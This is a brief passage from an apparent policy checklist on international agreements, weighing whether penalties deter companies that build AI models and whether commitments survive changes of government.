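3. **What does a breach cost?** A penalty deters a breach only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is larger than the gain. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $500,000, which is very little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. Losing government contracts could cost it much more.
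4. **Does it survive a change of government?** A promise is safer if it is in national law, has several years of funding and belongs to an agency whose staff stay when ministers leave. Organisers can also ask the main opposition party in each member country, before anyone signs, whether it would keep the promise.
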